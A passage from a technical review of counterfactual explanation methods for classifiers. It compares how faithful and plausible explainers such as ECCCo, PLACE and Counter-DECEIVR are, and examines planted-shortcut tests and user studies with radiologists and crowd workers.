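| GMSC, MLP | 3.84 / 2.13 | 3.79 / 1.81 | 4.09 / 0.63 | 4.10 / 0.95 |
| GMSC, JEM | 1.20 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.70 | 1.01 / 0.63 | 1.31 / 0.95 |
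| Handwritten digits, MLP | 0.243 / 0.420 | 0.246 / 0.306 | 0.248 / 0.301 | 0.247 / 0.344 |
| Handwritten digits, LeNet-5 | 0.248 / 0.387 | 0.248 / 0.310 | 0.248 / 0.301 | 0.249 / 0.335 |

The trade-off is clear for the ordinary networks on tabular data. On California housing, ECCCo's counterfactuals are 9 per cent less unfaithful than those of gradient search but 72 per cent less plausible. With the JEM, ECCCo improves on gradient search in both faithfulness and plausibility, and REVISE is about as faithful as ECCCo. The two goals conflict much less when the inputs a classifier associates with each class resemble the data.

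A classifier can be accurate and still learn an implausible representation of a class. For example, the MLP ensemble is slightly more accurate than the JEM ensemble on both California housing (88 against 86 per cent) and GMSC (75 against 74 per cent).

The results for digits are much weaker evidence. The unfaithfulness scores all lie between 0.243 and 0.249, a range of about 2 per cent. Some of the differences exceed two standard deviations across runs, so they may well be real, but they are too small to matter much to a viewer. ECCCo's counterfactuals for LeNet-5, which is 98 per cent accurate, are also less plausible than those from gradient search. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo is plausible if and only if the classifier has learned plausible explanations. The JEM results support this, but the digit results would support it only if LeNet-5 had learned implausible explanations,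 and the only evidence of that is the counterfactuals themselves.

They also credit the conformal term with an important role, but on California housing with the MLP, removing it raises unfaithfulness only from 3.69 to 3.70. Removing the energy term raises it to 4.03.

### How independent the faithfulness score is

ECCCo's search minimises the counterfactual's energy under the classifier, and its faithfulness score depends on samples generated using the same energy function. Both use the classifier's logits, so a good score could partly reflect what the search optimised.

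The sampler's settings bring its samples even closer to ECCCo's counterfactuals. In the experiments, the gradient has a coefficient of 1, for which Langevin sampling requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.41. Altmeyer and colleagues use 0.01, following common practice to speed up sampling. With so little noise, the sampler is nearly gradient descent on the energy, so it finds low-energy points instead of drawing a representative sample. ECCCo's energy term also pushes its counterfactuals towards low-energy points.

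The appendix describes a variant, ECCCo-L1, that penalises the unfaithfulness score directly. It generates the samples first, then penalises the counterfactual's distance from them, which is how unfaithfulness is measured. As one would expect, it did well on this score. On an artificial dataset of concentric circles with a JEM, its unfaithfulness was 0.28, against 0.69 for ECCCo. Altmeyer and colleagues dropped it because it was slow and had difficulty producing plausible counterfactuals.

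The circles dataset provides some evidence that the score does not just restate ECCCo's objective. Although ECCCo minimises the energy and REVISE searches through an autoencoder, REVISE had lower unfaithfulness with all four classifiers, for instance 0.32 against 0.69 with the JEM. These averages include failed attempts, however, and only about half of either explainer's counterfactuals for the JEM were valid.

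On another artificial dataset, with two linearly separable clusters, ECCCo's counterfactuals for an MLP with 99 per cent accuracy were more faithful than gradient search's (unfaithfulness of 0.17 against 0.46) but less plausible (implausibility of 0.31 against 0.07). ECCCo also moved the input more than twice as far. This is probably because the logit keeps rising beyond the cluster of real examples, so the lowest energies lie where there are no data. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots in this way without enough regularisation.

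A separate problem is that averaging distances gives the middle of a distribution a better score than typical members of it. With ten independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the centre is on average 3.1 away from a random draw, while two random draws are on average 4.4 apart. A random draw is perfectly faithful under the definition, yet it scores about 40 per cent worse than the centre. The implausibility score has the same bias.

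Plausibility scores can depend closely on how an explainer searches for counterfactuals. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) proposes PLACE, an explainer that uses a normalising flow, which is a reversible network that can calculate the probability density of any latent code. PLACE searches for a code with a high density in the target class, and the evaluation uses the same density to measure plausibility.

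On handwritten digits, PLACE has the best log density, at −120.7, compared with −134.1 and −135.7 for two other latent-space explainers. On faces, REVISE has a better log density than PLACE (−1,909 against −1,951), but its FID is worse (442.7 against 124.3) and its images are farther from the originals (an LPIPS distance of 0.95 against 0.21). A latent code can apparently be likely under the flow and still decode into a poor image. Calculating the density with a different model would at least separate the evaluation metric from the objective being optimized.

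### Priors, helpers and filters

An explainer that uses a generative model only considers the classifier's behaviour on images that model can produce. It can therefore give the same explanation for classifiers that work in completely different ways.

Suppose a generative model of the hospital's X-rays has one latent number t, which brightens the marker and widens the heart together, with m = t and h = 3t − 1. For our example classifier, the score of a generated image is

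0.2(3t − 1) + 6t − 3 = 6.6t − 3.2.

Now take a classifier that uses only the heart, with the score 2.2h − 1. For the same image its score is

2.2(3t − 1) − 1 = 6.6t − 3.2.

The explainer returns identical counterfactuals for both classifiers, and both sequences cross the boundary at a ratio of 0.52 and a marker brightness of 0.48. The flip rate, agreement with requested outputs, monotonicity and FID are also identical. Only an image outside the generator's range, such as one with a bright marker beside a narrow heart, would reveal that one classifier uses the marker and the other doesn't.

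A generative prior can exclude rare but possible inputs along with noise. In the example, it excludes the X-ray of a patient with a normal heart at a cardiac hospital, even though such a patient could attend one. The prior is usually defended on the grounds that it removes only images that never occur in practice, so the explanation loses nothing about how the classifier treats real inputs. That defence fails in this example, but it is a good answer to the charge that the prior hides pixel-level attacks, at least when the user doesn't care about attacks.

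The trade-off is milder for ECCCo+, which restricts the search to the main directions of variation. This made its digits much more plausible for the MLP but raised unfaithfulness from 0.243 to 0.246. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that vulnerable classifiers may be particularly sensitive to the variation left out. Such a classifier may use variation that looks like noise in the data.

Priors can also keep changing the image after the classifier no longer affects it. PLACE's decision term is max(0.55 − p, 0), where p is the target-class probability, so the term and its gradient are zero once p reaches 0.55. The flow's density and the distance penalties then determine how the image changes, unless p falls below 0.55 again.

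A robust helper classifier, as in Väth and colleagues' cone projection, affects the direction of the search more directly. If the helper's gradient is more than 30 degrees from the explained classifier's gradient, which is likely with so many pixels, the projection brings it to exactly 30 degrees. A projected direction of length 1 then has a component of 0.87 along the explained classifier's gradient and 0.5 at right angles to it, and the right-angled part comes entirely from the helper. The explained classifier's gradient is often noisy, so the helper may account for most of the visible change despite its smaller component. As well as removing noise, the projection adds a pattern that another model has learned.

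Because of its filter, ACE's search is guided by the classifier's response to denoised images, so it will give too little weight to any fine texture that the classifier relies on but denoising removes. By contrast, Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026) argue in *Counter-DECEIVR* that ACE adds so little noise that its changes stay nearly adversarial and don't show a viewer what changed. Both objections can be right at different noise levels, since weak noise lets adversarial patterns through and strong noise erases details that the classifier may depend on.

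All these additions are still defensible as long as the explanation is labeled correctly. A counterfactual from ACE explains the classifier's response to denoised images, and one from REVISE explains its response to images that the autoencoder can generate. Repeating the search with a different generator or filter would show which changes depend on the addition. A change that appears in both searches is more likely to come from the classifier, although two generators trained on the same hospital's X-rays could have the same entanglement.

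### Curves over editing strength

Most explainers have a setting for how strongly they edit an image, so a single row in a results table partly reflects the chosen setting. Ntrougkas and colleagues avoid this by varying the strength and comparing whole curves. Their explainer, Counter-DECEIVR, applies to deepfake detectors, which classify images of faces as real or manipulated. It works in four steps:

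1. Run the image backwards through FLUX.1-dev, a pretrained image generator, until it is close to noise.
2. Return towards the original image for the first τ of 28 steps.
3. For the remaining steps, follow the generator's own direction with the prompt "A real face", and add a push from the detector's gradient.
4. During these later steps, concentrate the changes in the regions that contributed most to the detector's decision, according to a GradCAM map.

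A lower τ leaves more steps for editing, which produces a stronger change. Ntrougkas and colleagues tested two detectors on 400 manipulated images from each of two datasets, FaceForensics++ (FF++) and Celeb-DF. They plotted COUT, which is high when a few heavily changed pixels are enough to switch the decision, against the FID between the counterfactuals and their originals. The table shows each explainer's best COUT at an FID between 10 and 30, for a detector based on EfficientNet. DISC fits a separate network to every image. The Stable Diffusion baseline is fine-tuned with the detector's gradient.

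| Explainer | FF++: flip rate | FF++: COUT | FF++: FID | Celeb-DF: flip rate | Celeb-DF: COUT | Celeb-DF: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISC | 100% | 0.19 | 14.3 | 100% | 0.46 | 12.5 |
| ACE | 55% | −0.10 | 28.0 | 50% | −0.11 | 21.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 98% | 0.44 | 18.7 | 95% | 0.30 | 27.5 |
| Counter-DECEIVR | 100% | 0.82 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.61 | 20.4 |

On FF++, Counter-DECEIVR convincingly outperforms Stable Diffusion, with nearly twice the COUT at the same FID. The comparison with DISC on Celeb-DF is less clear, because DISC's FID is much lower and its curve comes close to Counter-DECEIVR's there. Counter-DECEIVR's advantage over Stable Diffusion on FF++ also shrinks with the other detector, a Swin-v2 network, where the scores are 0.75 and 0.73. Ntrougkas and colleagues had to rebuild DISC and the Stable Diffusion baseline from their descriptions because neither had published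 code.

FID against the originals mainly measures how much the explainer changed the images, and COUT also rewards confidence, so the curves only approximately plot plausibility against faithfulness. Ntrougkas and colleagues consider neither very low nor very high FIDs ideal.

More seriously, the detector's push is small, starting at 10 per cent of the length of the generator's step and falling to 5 per cent. Small pushes in a consistent direction can add up, but a generator with the prompt "A real face" might make a manipulated face look real to the detector without any push. When τ is 28, the explainer only reconstructs the original, and no decisions flip. Ntrougkas and colleagues take this as evidence that the guided edit causes the flips, but that setting removes both the detector's push and the generator's freedom to edit. Keeping τ low and switching off only the push would separate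 their effects.

In their example of the generator's influence, the counterfactual of one face loses its glasses at low values of τ, which they attribute to the generator's prior and not to the detector's evidence. A viewer who saw only that image could easily conclude that the glasses had made the detector more likely to flag the face.

The ECCCo paper's results show a rough trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. For the MLP on California housing, ECCCo is the most faithful, REVISE is the most plausible, and ECCCo+ falls between them, with none beating another on both measures. For the JEM, ECCCo+ and REVISE score almost the same, at 1.28 and 1.39 on the faithfulness measure and 0.60 and 0.59 on the plausibility measure. Changing the classifier reduced the trade-off more than changing the explainer did.

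### Changing the classifier

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, build on this by training classifiers so that their faithful counterfactuals become plausible. During training, they repeatedly search for a counterfactual x′ for some of the training examples and pair it with a real example x⁺ of the target class. They then add the difference

E(x⁺ | y⁺) − E(x′ | y⁺)

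to the usual training loss. Minimising it lowers the energy of the real example and raises that of the counterfactual. The two effects balance out as the counterfactuals come to resemble real data.

Unfinished counterfactuals provide a second training signal. Early in each search, no feature has changed by more than a small amount ε. The method takes the most altered input within this limit and trains the classifier to keep giving it the original label. This is a form of adversarial training that needs no separate search for adversarial examples.

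In the hospital example, suppose the counterfactual and the real X-ray have equally bright markers, but the ratio is 0.45 in the counterfactual and 0.60 in the real X-ray. They then differ only in the heart, by three steps of 0.05. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises the heart's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves the marker's weight at 6. Repeated updates would make the classifier use the heart more, so a plausible counterfactual with a wide heart would become a more accurate explanation. But real X-rays of enlarged hearts still mostly carry the marker, and this update does not train the classifier to stop using it.

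The experiments compared counterfactual training with ordinary training of the same MLP on nine datasets. The second and third columns show the percentage by which implausibility fell. The second column measures implausibility as the average distance of counterfactuals from real examples, and the third as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between counterfactuals and real examples. A negative number means the counterfactuals became less plausible.

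| Data | Fall in distance | Fall in MMD | Validity, ordinary training | Validity, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable clusters | 26% | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Circles | 59% | 94% | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Moons | 20% | 8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overlapping clusters | −2% | −28% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Adult (census) | 0% | 34% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| California housing | 11% | 63% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default | 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
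| GMSC | 11% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | −70% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method made counterfactuals more plausible on most datasets, but the largest gains were on artificial ones. The average distance fell by about 10 per cent on three of the four real tabular datasets and hardly at all on the census data. MMD fell more, though with greater uncertainty. The estimated 70 per cent fall for digits has a standard error of 218 percentage points, so it is almost uninformative. Altmeyer and colleagues instead point to examples in which the digits became recognisable.

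Average validity fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, but without the circles data it fell from almost 1.00 to 0.90. The plausibility scores cover only valid counterfactuals, so on the census and credit card data they leave out about 30 per cent of the attempts after counterfactual training. The remaining counterfactuals may have come from easier inputs. Altmeyer and colleagues don't regard lower validity as a defect, since the training removes implausible ways to cross the boundary with small changes, and a longer search can recover some of the failures.

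Robustness improved more consistently. As adversarial changes grew larger, the accuracy of some ordinary classifiers fell almost to zero, while classifiers with counterfactual training remained far more accurate. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on GMSC, where it fell substantially. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the ordinary classifier was more accurate there because it relied on meaningless associations. In an ablation, the energy difference accounted for most of the gain in plausibility in the best settings, and adversarial training added more on some datasets, including the census data and digits.

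Comparing the explainers used during training offers indirect evidence about generative priors. ECCCo without its conformal term generally worked best, while REVISE often brought smaller improvements and was more likely to make plausibility worse. This would be expected if REVISE's counterfactuals partly reflect its autoencoder, because training on them would then correct the classifier for something it hasn't learned. Differences in how well the two search methods work could also contribute.

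The method also lets the classifier's owner protect features that people cannot change, such as age. The energy difference then ignores any mismatch in those features, so the classifier has to make its counterfactuals plausible using the other features. Altmeyer and colleagues measured the effect with integrated gradients, which measure each feature's contribution to a prediction by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline input. Sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero on the credit card data but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on GMSC. An owner who already knew about the hospital's marker could try protecting it in the same way, but would have to check that it worked, given the GMSC result.

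Counterfactual training takes longer than ordinary training, and the more plausible counterfactuals can require larger changes to the input. When age or certain rows of pixels were protected, the average distance to a valid counterfactual fell on most datasets but rose by 18 per cent on the credit card data and 35 per cent on digits. Using the method for only the second half of training also improved results, so an owner could probably fine-tune an existing classifier this way. But for someone auditing a classifier already in use, the new counterfactuals would explain the fine-tuned version rather than the one that made the decisions.

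## Tests on classifiers whose behaviour is known, and tests with people

Anyone can check an explanation of the X-ray classifier with two features, because its weights are known. Deep networks have no such answer key, but researchers can create part of one by training a classifier on data in which a chosen feature predicts the label. A planted-feature test has four steps:

1. Build training images in which the feature, such as a hospital's marker, goes with the label.
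2. Train the classifier and confirm that it relies on the feature.
3. Generate counterfactuals and count how often they change the feature.
4. Repeat the test with a classifier trained on images in which the feature and the label are unrelated.

Step 2 is necessary because a classifier may ignore a correlation in its training data if something else predicts the label better. Step 4 provides a baseline. If the counterfactuals change the marker equally often for both classifiers, the change probably comes from the explainer.

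### Smiles confounded with gender

In a 2019 test of this kind, Singla and colleagues trained one smile classifier on photographs in which everyone who smiled was a man, and another on photographs balanced by gender. They then used a separate gender classifier to compare each original face with its counterfactual.

| Classifier | Requested decision | Gender changed | Counterfactuals classed as male |
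|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Smiling | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Biased | Not smiling | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Unbiased | Smiling | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Unbiased | Not smiling | 0.08 | 0.47 |

When the explainer removed smiles, gender changed more than four times as often for the biased classifier as for the unbiased one. When it added smiles, the two classifiers differed by only 5 percentage points. The results for the unbiased classifier suggest that about 48 per cent of the original faces were men. If so, removing smiles for the biased classifier turned about two-thirds of the men into women, but adding smiles turned only about 15 per cent of the women into men.

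A faithful explainer could produce this asymmetry. Suppose the biased classifier's score is 6 × smile + 2 × male − 3, where each feature is 0 or 1. Its output for a woman who isn't smiling is 0.05, and adding a smile raises it to 0.95, which is above the requested 0.9. Its output for a smiling man is 0.99, and removing his smile lowers it only to 0.27. To get below the requested 0.1, the explainer has to change his gender too. Measuring the real classifier's response to a change in gender alone would show whether this is the reason.

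The generator may also have inherited the bias, since Singla and colleagues warn that a GAN trained on biased data reproduces it. If a generator learned from photographs in which only men smile, it might change gender along with the smile even for a classifier that ignores gender. The comparison between 0.35 and 0.08 therefore isolates the classifier's effect only if both explainers learned from the same images. Of the faces with requested smiles, 48 per cent were still women, which is some evidence against a strong inherited bias. A more conclusive test would explain both classifiers twice, once with a generator trained on biased photographs and once with a generator trained on balanced ones.

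### Shortcuts of known strength

Weng and colleagues planted shortcuts at three strengths. For cardiomegaly, they built training sets in which 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the X-rays with the disease also showed a pacemaker; at 50 per cent, the two were uncorrelated. They did the same for three other pairs, including chest drains and pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung).

They then used FastDiME to add or remove the shortcut, guided by a separate classifier that detects it. The resulting images show how much the disease classifier's output changes when the shortcut changes, which is the evidence step 2 requires. They don't explain the disease classifier's decision, so they don't test an explainer of it. The table gives the mean absolute change in the disease classifier's output.

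| Label and shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The response grows with the planted correlation in every row. It isn't zero for the balanced classifiers, probably in part because the edits have side effects that raise the output for some images and lower it for others. These changes cancel out in signed averages. For the balanced pacemaker classifier, the output rose by an average of only 0.01 when FastDiME removed pacemakers and 0.02 when it added them. For the fully confounded classifier, removing a pacemaker lowered the output by 0.40 on average and adding one raised it by 0.26.

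Weng and colleagues also measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The fully confounded cardiomegaly classifier's AUROC was 0.98 on X-rays with the same correlation and 0.58 on balanced ones. They point out that such a drop doesn't show which shortcut the classifier uses. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to carry text markers, the classifier could be using either.

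A weak response may mean the edit failed. Removing chest drains lowered the fully confounded classifier's output by only 0.04, while adding them raised it by 0.22. FastDiME changed the drain detector's output by only 0.22 on average, so many drains may have remained partly visible. FastDiME could also change signs of the disease along with the shortcut. To limit this, Weng and colleagues trained the detectors for the medical shortcuts only on images with the disease and used a mask to restrict the area FastDiME could change.

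Classifiers like these would make a good test for an explainer. Counterfactuals for the cardiomegaly decision should add or remove pacemakers often for the fully confounded classifier, less often for the 75 per cent one and rarely for the balanced one. The explainer from Singla and colleagues' 2022 X-ray study might do badly, because its training penalises the loss of pacemakers. They report that pacemakers mattered little to the classifier they were explaining, so the penalty was reasonable there. If a classifier did rely on pacemakers, the penalty would help to hide that.

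### The dominant-feature rate

In their 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues turn the planted-feature test into a score. One of their datasets contains pictures of a square on a plain background. The square's brightness is the relevant feature, but the background's brightness correlates with it and covers more pixels, so the classifier learns to rely on the background. The dominant-feature rate is

DR = R_actual / R_true.

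R_true is the rate at which the dominant feature outweighs its competitor, and R_actual is the rate at which the counterfactuals change the dominant feature. If the background dominates in 80 of 100 images and the counterfactuals change it in 60, R_actual is 75 per cent of R_true.

The ideal value is 100 per cent, and a higher value means that the explainer changes the dominant feature too often. An explainer can score 100 per cent and still make errors, because the two rates need not refer to the same images. If the background dominates in 80 images and the explainer changes it in 80, the two groups may have only 60 images in common.

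Bender and colleagues also measure whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the correct answers examines the counterfactuals and proposes corrected training data. After retraining, they test the classifier on data without the planted correlation and calculate the gain as the fall in errors divided by the original errors. If accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, errors halve, so the gain is 50 per cent.

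The table gives the dominant-feature rate, then the gain, in per cent. The tag is the copyright mark that correlates with smiling. In the tissue images, all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

| Explainer | Squares | Faces with tag | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 36.7 / 0.0 | 70.0 / 37.8 | 12.8 / 7.0 |
| DiME | 0.0 / 9.3 | 74.7 / 3.0 | 2.1 / −3.8 |
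| FastDiME | 7.4 / −3.3 | 86.6 / 8.3 | 64.5 / 16.3 |
| SCE | 103.9 / 93.4 | 81.7 / 69.6 | 64.8 / 22.0 |

On the squares, DiME and FastDiME almost never changed the background, although the classifier relies on it. Both scores are calculated only from successful flips, so ACE's 36.7 per cent is based on the few images it flipped. The complete SCE method did much better. When Bender and colleagues removed the parts that keep its changes sparse, it still flipped every image, but its dominant-feature rate fell to 25.8 per cent.

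Changing the right feature isn't always enough. FastDiME has the highest rate on the faces with a tag, but its gain there is only 8.3 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent for SCE. Most of FastDiME's counterfactuals on these faces also failed to flip the prediction of a distilled copy of the classifier, so many of its changes were probably adversarial.

The score also depends on identifying the dominant feature correctly. Bender and colleagues give a large pixel area as an example of what makes a feature dominant. That works for the squares, but in the hospital example the heart covers far more pixels than the marker and hardly affects the output. A score based on area would be high for the misleading explanation. It is safer to edit each feature separately and run the classifier, as Weng and colleagues do with shortcuts.

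### Clinical measurements as a partial answer key

Medical knowledge can provide a partial answer key for a classifier without a planted feature. In their 2022 study, Singla and colleagues measured two signs of disease in X-rays and their counterfactuals:

- For cardiomegaly, they used the cardiothoracic ratio, calculated from a network's outlines of the heart and lungs. A ratio above 0.5 indicates an enlarged heart.
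- For pleural effusion, they used the costophrenic recess, the narrow corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall. Fluid blunts its sharp angle. An object detector finds the recess and scores how healthy it looks.

Singla and colleagues compared each X-ray with its own counterfactual. The cardiothoracic ratio rose when the explainer added cardiomegaly and fell when the explainer removed it. The costophrenic recess score fell when the explainer added an effusion and rose when it removed one. Paired t-tests gave p-values below 0.0001, and Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses clinically relevant information.

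The p-values show that the average changes are unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large they are. With enough X-rays, even a tiny widening of the heart would be statistically significant. The 2019 study also made a more demanding comparison between generated hearts and real ones from other patients. Heart sizes in the healthy counterfactuals did not differ significantly from those in real healthy X-rays at the 1 per cent level, but heart sizes in the diseased counterfactuals did differ from those in real diseased X-rays.

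The conclusion about the classifier follows only if its output depends on the heart's width. As in the hospital example, an explainer with a generative model can widen the heart even when the classifier relies on the marker, and that explanation would pass the clinical test. A faithful counterfactual for the marker-based classifier would leave the ratio unchanged and fail. Passing the test therefore supports faithfulness only alongside separate evidence that the classifier uses the medical sign.

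### Automatic scores for plausibility

In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues note that faithfulness is hard to measure without a ground truth and that synthetic datasets may help. They mainly evaluated plausibility and success rates themselves. They ran five explainers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with nine classifiers in total, and requested every possible target class for 100 images.

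Success rates depended heavily on the target class. On the digits, the explainer PIECE succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts to turn a 4 into a 9, but in only 9 per cent of attempts to turn a 7 into a 6. It reached 27 per cent of all requested targets, yet 79 per cent of the images had at least one success. The second figure makes PIECE look more reliable than it was, and a planted-feature test with a single, easy target could mislead in the same way.

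To measure plausibility, they propose Moran's I, a statistic from geography that measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values:

I = (n/W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Here n is the number of pixels and x̄ is their average value. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixel j is one of the eight pixels around pixel i and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. An image made of large, even areas scores close to 1, and random noise scores about 0. A checkerboard also scores about 0, because each inner pixel has four neighbours of its own colour and four of the other, which cancel out. In one example, an image of a 7 scored 0.72, and a counterfactual with a checkerboard pattern in one corner scored 0.45. The statistic is useful for finding such artefacts, but it doesn't depend on the classifier, and an unchanged image keeps its original score.

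Kareem and colleagues found little agreement between plausibility measures. The rank correlation between Moran's I and structural similarity to real images of the target class was 0.26 for digits and 0.17 for photographs. The correlation between structural similarity and IM1, the autoencoder score, was 0.01 for digits and −0.07 for photographs. They suggest that human judgement may be essential for assessing plausibility, and they plan a user study.

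### What crowd workers could see

In a 2019 study, Singla and colleagues gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk three tasks and took the majority of eight votes as the answer to each question. In one task, workers saw two counterfactuals of the same face and chose the younger or the more smiling one. When the images came from opposite ends of the sequence, the majority was right for 94 per cent of the age pairs and about 90 per cent of the smile pairs. Without that restriction, the figures fell to 73 and 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

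In another task, workers chose which of four attributes was changing. They were right for 99 per cent of the smiles, 87 per cent of the beards, 72 per cent of the age changes and 50 per cent of the fringes. People can fairly be asked these questions because the answers are visible in the images. The results show that most of the changes were noticeable and that viewers could usually put them in order.

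The third task used the biased and unbiased smile classifiers. Workers chose whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing. Singla and colleagues counted "smile" as correct for both classifiers, so a worker who never noticed gender would have had a perfect score. The reported accuracy was 87.5 per cent for the biased classifier and 100 per cent for the unbiased one. If the aim is to detect bias, the high score for the biased classifier is a poor result, because workers reported a gender change in only 12.5 per cent of its explanations.

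Singla and colleagues consider this roughly equal to the gender classifier's detection rate. It matches the 0.12 for added smiles but is well below the 0.35 for removed ones. Agreement between workers was also barely better than chance (kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The gender change is much easier to see next to the unbiased classifier's explanation of the same face, but Singla and colleagues point out that a real user would have no unbiased classifier to compare with.

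### What radiologists believed about the classifier

In Singla and colleagues' 2022 study, twelve radiology residents each examined six X-rays. The classifier had classified two as positive for cardiomegaly, two as borderline and two as negative. The residents first saw each decision without an explanation. They then saw a heat map, a CycleGAN video and a video from Singla and colleagues' explainer, in random order, and rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5.

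| Statement | No explanation | Heat map | CycleGAN | Singla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the system made its assessment | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| The changes are related to cardiomegaly | – | – | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| The images look like chest X-rays | – | – | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| The images look like this patient's X-ray | – | – | 4.51 | 4.14 |

Residents are well qualified to judge the last three statements, which are about anatomy and image quality. CycleGAN's images looked more realistic, while the changes in the other videos were more clearly related to the disease. Singla and colleagues call the second statement a measure of "classifier's decision justification", but it is only about the disease, so a resident can agree with it whatever the classifier uses.

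The first statement measures how well residents felt they understood the system. The only significant difference was between Singla and colleagues' explainer and no explanation (p = 0.018). Their explainer's ratings did not differ significantly from those of CycleGAN, which doesn't use the classifier. The p-value is probably too low, because the test treats the 72 ratings of each explanation as independent, although each resident gave six of them.

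Singla and colleagues write that 57 per cent of responses chose their explainer's explanation as the most helpful, but their table gives it a mean of 0.24, which would be 24 per cent for a yes-or-no choice. Their explainer has the highest figure either way.

The written comments show how easily people think they know the classifier's reasoning. Even with no explanation, some residents said they understood the decision because it was correct, or because they assumed the system measured the heart's width as they would. A video of a growing heart would strengthen that assumption whether or not it was true.

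Residents mentioned changes unrelated to cardiomegaly, such as the density of the image, in 17 responses to Singla and colleagues' videos and 17 responses to the CycleGAN videos. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned these features as shortcuts. But the CycleGAN videos can't reflect anything the classifier has learned, so the density changes may come from the way these generators make images, or from the X-rays they were trained on.

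### Correct and incorrect predictions

Cohen and colleagues tested whether explanations help radiologists recognise a classifier's mistakes. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, each assessed 240 positive predictions, half of them false, covering six findings. The more experienced radiologist has the same initials as a co-author of the paper. Both radiologists saw every prediction once with three gradient-based heat maps and once with an animated counterfactual and its own heat map, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

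With the counterfactual, radiologists' confidence in true positives rose by 0.15 points (p = 0.01), while their confidence in false positives rose by 0.04, which was not significant (p = 0.57). *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays*, a later report of the same study, concludes that counterfactuals make radiologists more confident in correct predictions but that false positives remained hard to detect.

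These results don't show that counterfactuals helped the readers tell true positives from false positives. The two increases in confidence differ by 0.11 points, with a standard error of about 0.09 if all the ratings are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ideally, confidence in false positives would have fallen. Cohen and colleagues say that the results raise concerns about overconfidence, though some of the labels may also have been wrong.

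The results were more encouraging for masses. Confidence rose by 0.25 for true positives and fell by 0.15 for false positives, though each average comes from only 40 pairs of ratings. The classifier sometimes mistook an implanted port for a mass, and the animation showed the port shrinking. A radiologist can recognise a port and reject the prediction, so a counterfactual can be useful when the error is visible and the explanation is faithful.

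The radiologists also rated whether the classifier was using the correct feature, and Cohen and colleagues report that it generally was. However, the regions that changed in the counterfactuals overlapped little with experts' outlines of the disease. For pneumothorax, the overlap was 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match, although the classifier was reasonably accurate. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use spurious features or another disease, or that the outlines may be wrong.

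One radiologist suspected that the classifier was using the chest tube to predict pneumothorax. The animation can't confirm this, since the autoencoder might have changed something else along with the tube. Removing only the tube from the X-ray and running the classifier again would test the suspicion.
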